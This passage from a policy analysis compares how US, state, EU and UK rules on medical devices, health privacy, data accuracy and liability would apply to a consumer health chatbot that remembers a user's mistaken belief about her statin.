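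Regulators can deal with memory better through testing before release. The FDA is considering evaluating "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed" (quoted by Innolitics), rather than the underlying model alone. That configuration would include an assistant's memory. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, calls the approach competency-based because it resembles the way medicine assesses clinicians.

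The ten proposed areas of testing already include long conversations, false confidence and resistance to excessive reassurance. A maker could add tests with year-old profiles containing true statements, outdated ones and misconceptions, and compare the answers with those from an empty profile. A change plan would cover updates to the extraction or retrieval software, and the maker would repeat the same tests after each update.

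### HIPAA, the FTC and two states

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, certain companies that process their data, and contractors that handle patient information for them. If a patient tells her clinic to send her record to a consumer app that has no contract with the clinic, HIPAA protects the clinic's copy but not the app's.

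Athni reports that Amazon and Verily market their assistants as HIPAA-compliant, that OpenAI and Microsoft do not, and that Anthropic's consumer product is not fully covered. OpenAI says that Health in ChatGPT is not intended for clinical use or for organisations that HIPAA covers, and that it does not sign the contract such organisations require from a contractor. OpenAI has separate products for those organisations.

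HIPAA gives patients the right to ask for amendments to their records. A clinic must normally respond within 60 days and may take 30 more. It can refuse if the record is accurate and complete, or if somebody else created the entry and is still available to correct it. After a refusal, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the clinic must link to the disputed entry and include when it later discloses that entry.

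This is a good model for disputed beliefs, because both versions stay in the record and later readers learn of the dispute. But the right does not apply to most consumer assistants. Even after a clinic amends its record, the old statement may remain in ChatGPT's memory.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap by acting against unfair or deceptive business practices, including health claims that lack adequate evidence and broken privacy promises. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users when someone obtains their data without their permission, even if the company itself shared it. Neither power was designed for a false memory that stays private. The FTC could try to treat storing such a memory as an unfair practice, but it would have to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that users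 could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh the injury.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm, especially to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. The inquiry is a study and doesn't accuse the companies of wrongdoing. It focuses more on emotional attachment than on medical accuracy, but the answers could show regulators how companies monitor what their chatbots do over many sessions.

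Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, protects health data that HIPAA does not cover, including data that a company infers. A company needs consent to collect more data than it needs to provide the service a user requested. Users can obtain their data, withdraw consent and have the data deleted, but the act gives them no right to correct it. Marian could make the company delete the line about her statin, but could not make it add a note that the claim is disputed.

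California offers more protection. Its general privacy law lets residents ask larger businesses to correct inaccurate personal information. If a business refuses to correct health information, the user can add a statement of up to 250 words about each disputed item, much like HIPAA's statement of disagreement. A separate medical privacy law treats some businesses that offer software for managing medical information as health care providers, though whether it covers a general chatbot is debatable.

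Two newer California laws took effect in January 2026. One bars AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. The other requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and, in some circumstances, to disclose that they are not human. Neither law requires the health information an assistant gives to be accurate.

### The European Union

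Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers a piece of software also depends on its intended purpose, which authorities judge from the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. Lifestyle software is not a device, and general-purpose software does not become one just because people use it for health questions. If the maker intends the software to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, Rule 11 of the regulation puts it at least in class IIa, which requires an outside body to assess it. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A product meant to tell patients whether to keep taking heart medicines could easily fall in one of these higher classes. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the classification of some software.

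The EU's AI Act builds on this system, treating AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, makers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the act calls feedback loops. This closely describes an assistant whose answers shape what it later remembers. The act also exempts changes from a new assessment if the maker planned them and an assessor reviewed them in advance, as the FDA's change plans do. Lawyers could argue over whether a system "continues to learn" when it adds to its memory but its model stays fixed.

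These duties do not apply yet. As adopted in 2024, the act set August 2, 2027 as their start date for high-risk AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2, 2028. Bans on certain harmful practices, including some forms of manipulation, have applied since February 2025. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, though Marian already knows this.

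The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the assistant counts as a medical device. It treats health data as especially sensitive, so a company usually needs the user's explicit consent to process it. It also requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data, even if no one has complained. Users can also demand that the company correct inaccurate data or complete incomplete data, for example by adding a statement.

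Under the GDPR, whether personal data is accurate depends on what the data is for. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU's highest court explained that a candidate can't use the right to correction to fix wrong answers, because the script accurately records what the candidate wrote. By the same logic, "User believes her statin causes memory loss" is accurate even if the statin is harmless, though it may be incomplete without the correction Marian received. If the note left out "user believes" and the assistant used it as a medical fact, it would then be inaccurate. The GDPR therefore gives companies a legal reason to keep those words, although models in the MIST experiments often followed a claim despite that label.

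A company has no way of knowing whether Marian's statin affects her memory, but it does know that the claim came from her and that no clinician confirmed it. It seems reasonable for the software to record both facts, since it will use the claim to give health advice.

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation on electronic health records, is more explicit about where information came from. Patients will be able to add information to their own records, where it must be clearly distinguishable as theirs, but they will not be able to alter what clinicians entered. These rights begin to apply in March 2029, first for patient summaries, prescriptions and dispensing records. They cover official health records and the services that give patients access to them, but not a chatbot's private memory. The rule still shows that legislators consider labelling information by source practical for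 national health systems, so it is hard to argue that an assistant couldn't do it too.

Liability law is also changing. A new EU directive treats software as a product if it is placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and people injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence. It is less clear whether wrong advice counts as a defect. In a 2021 case under the old rules, a reader was hurt after following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, which should have said minutes. The EU's court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An assistant differs from a printed column because the software itself produces the advice for one person, but courts have not yet settled how much that matters.

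### The United Kingdom

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), takes a similar approach. In 2023 it said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is one. A chatbot that connects to patients' records and invites questions about their treatment is therefore more likely to count as a medical device than an ordinary chatbot, regardless of any disclaimer. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

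UK data protection law keeps the GDPR's accuracy principle and right to rectification. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, a record of an opinion should make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. A doctor's mistaken first diagnosis can stay in the notes as an accurate record of what the doctor thought, as long as the notes also make the later finding clear. An assistant could likewise keep Marian's theory, labelled as hers, and record any later test result alongside it.

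### The test case

The table shows how these rules would apply to Marian's September answer if she lived in each place. The assistant is assumed to be a general-purpose one that HIPAA doesn't cover and whose maker says it has no medical purpose.

| Where Marian lives | Data about her | The company's claims | The quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | The FTC could act on a leak or a broken privacy promise, but hardly on a false memory alone | The FTC could challenge unsupported promises of reliable health advice | The FDA could treat the function as a device despite the disclaimer, but has not said when it would |
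| Washington | She can have the line deleted | The state can act against deceptive claims | No specific state rule |
| California | She can ask for a correction or, if the company refuses, add a statement | The assistant may not imply that it is a licensed clinician | No specific state rule |
| European Union | The company must take reasonable steps to keep the line accurate, and she can have it corrected or completed | Consumer law bans misleading claims | Device law applies if the company's materials show a medical purpose; the AI Act's high-risk duties would come later |
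| United Kingdom | Much the same as in the EU | Consumer law bans misleading claims | The MHRA could act if the product has a medical purpose |

Marian could also sue, as Winters has done, but a court would decide after the harm had happened and would need proof that the answer caused it.

The rights to delete and correct data, like the products' memory controls, depend on Marian to use them, and she has little reason to because she believes the line is true. Only the GDPR and its UK version put a general duty of accuracy on the company, so they give a regulator the best grounds for acting before she complains. Under them, a regulator could require the company to record the line as Marian's belief rather than as a fact, but the model could still give bad advice about it.

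A company can easily satisfy the rules on claims by advertising modestly and printing a disclaimer, and still give Marian the same answer. Device law could require evidence that the answers are safe, but it is also the law companies can most easily avoid by describing their product carefully. The FDA has suggested that a disclaimer may not make an answer less directive. This would matter a great deal here, but so far it applies only to functions that already count as devices.

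### Lighter or stricter treatment

Businesses argue that heavy regulation would keep useful tools from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a regulatory system that is too strict or too loose could delay access, discourage investment and cede American leadership in medical AI. The Chamber wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device from the new system. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the agency has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software. If device rules made memory too expensive to offer, Marian would lose the reminder of her penicillin allergy along with the line about her statin, and she might ask a less carefully designed chatbot instead.

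Approval before sale also suits these products poorly. Innolitics argues that a study done before release examines one version of a model, whereas later monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would benefit from lighter requirements before sale, but the argument is persuasive for software that remembers its users, because a profile that takes a year to build does not exist on the day of release. The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty at first in return for stronger monitoring after release. According to Arnold & Porter, it is unclear whether the agency would need new legislation to carry out its ideas.

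*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. This argument for stricter treatment is even stronger for consumer assistants that remember their users. Marian's doctor can't see her profile, and Marian can't tell which stored line led to an answer, but the company can rerun her question without that line. Gonzalez and Newberger themselves ask whether the January changes put innovation ahead of patient safety.

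One monitoring option in the discussion paper is for independent clinicians to review samples of real answers. A clinician who read only the September answer might find it reasonable, since doctors do discuss side effects of statins. To spot the error, they would need to know that the only evidence was a remark Marian made in March and that the assistant had disputed it at the time. If the company had stored only the short line, the reviewer couldn't learn either fact.

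Little is known about the harm from memory, so it would be excessive to regulate a chatbot as a medical device merely because it remembers a symptom. A narrower duty on companies whose assistants use remembered health information is easier to defend. They would have to record the source of each statement, keep corrections attached to it, and test how old profiles affect advice about a few dangerous decisions, such as stopping a prescribed drug. The first two requirements resemble rules that hospitals already follow or soon will. The testing would cost more, but only the companies have the data to do it, and the results would help regulators decide whether memory needs stricter rules.
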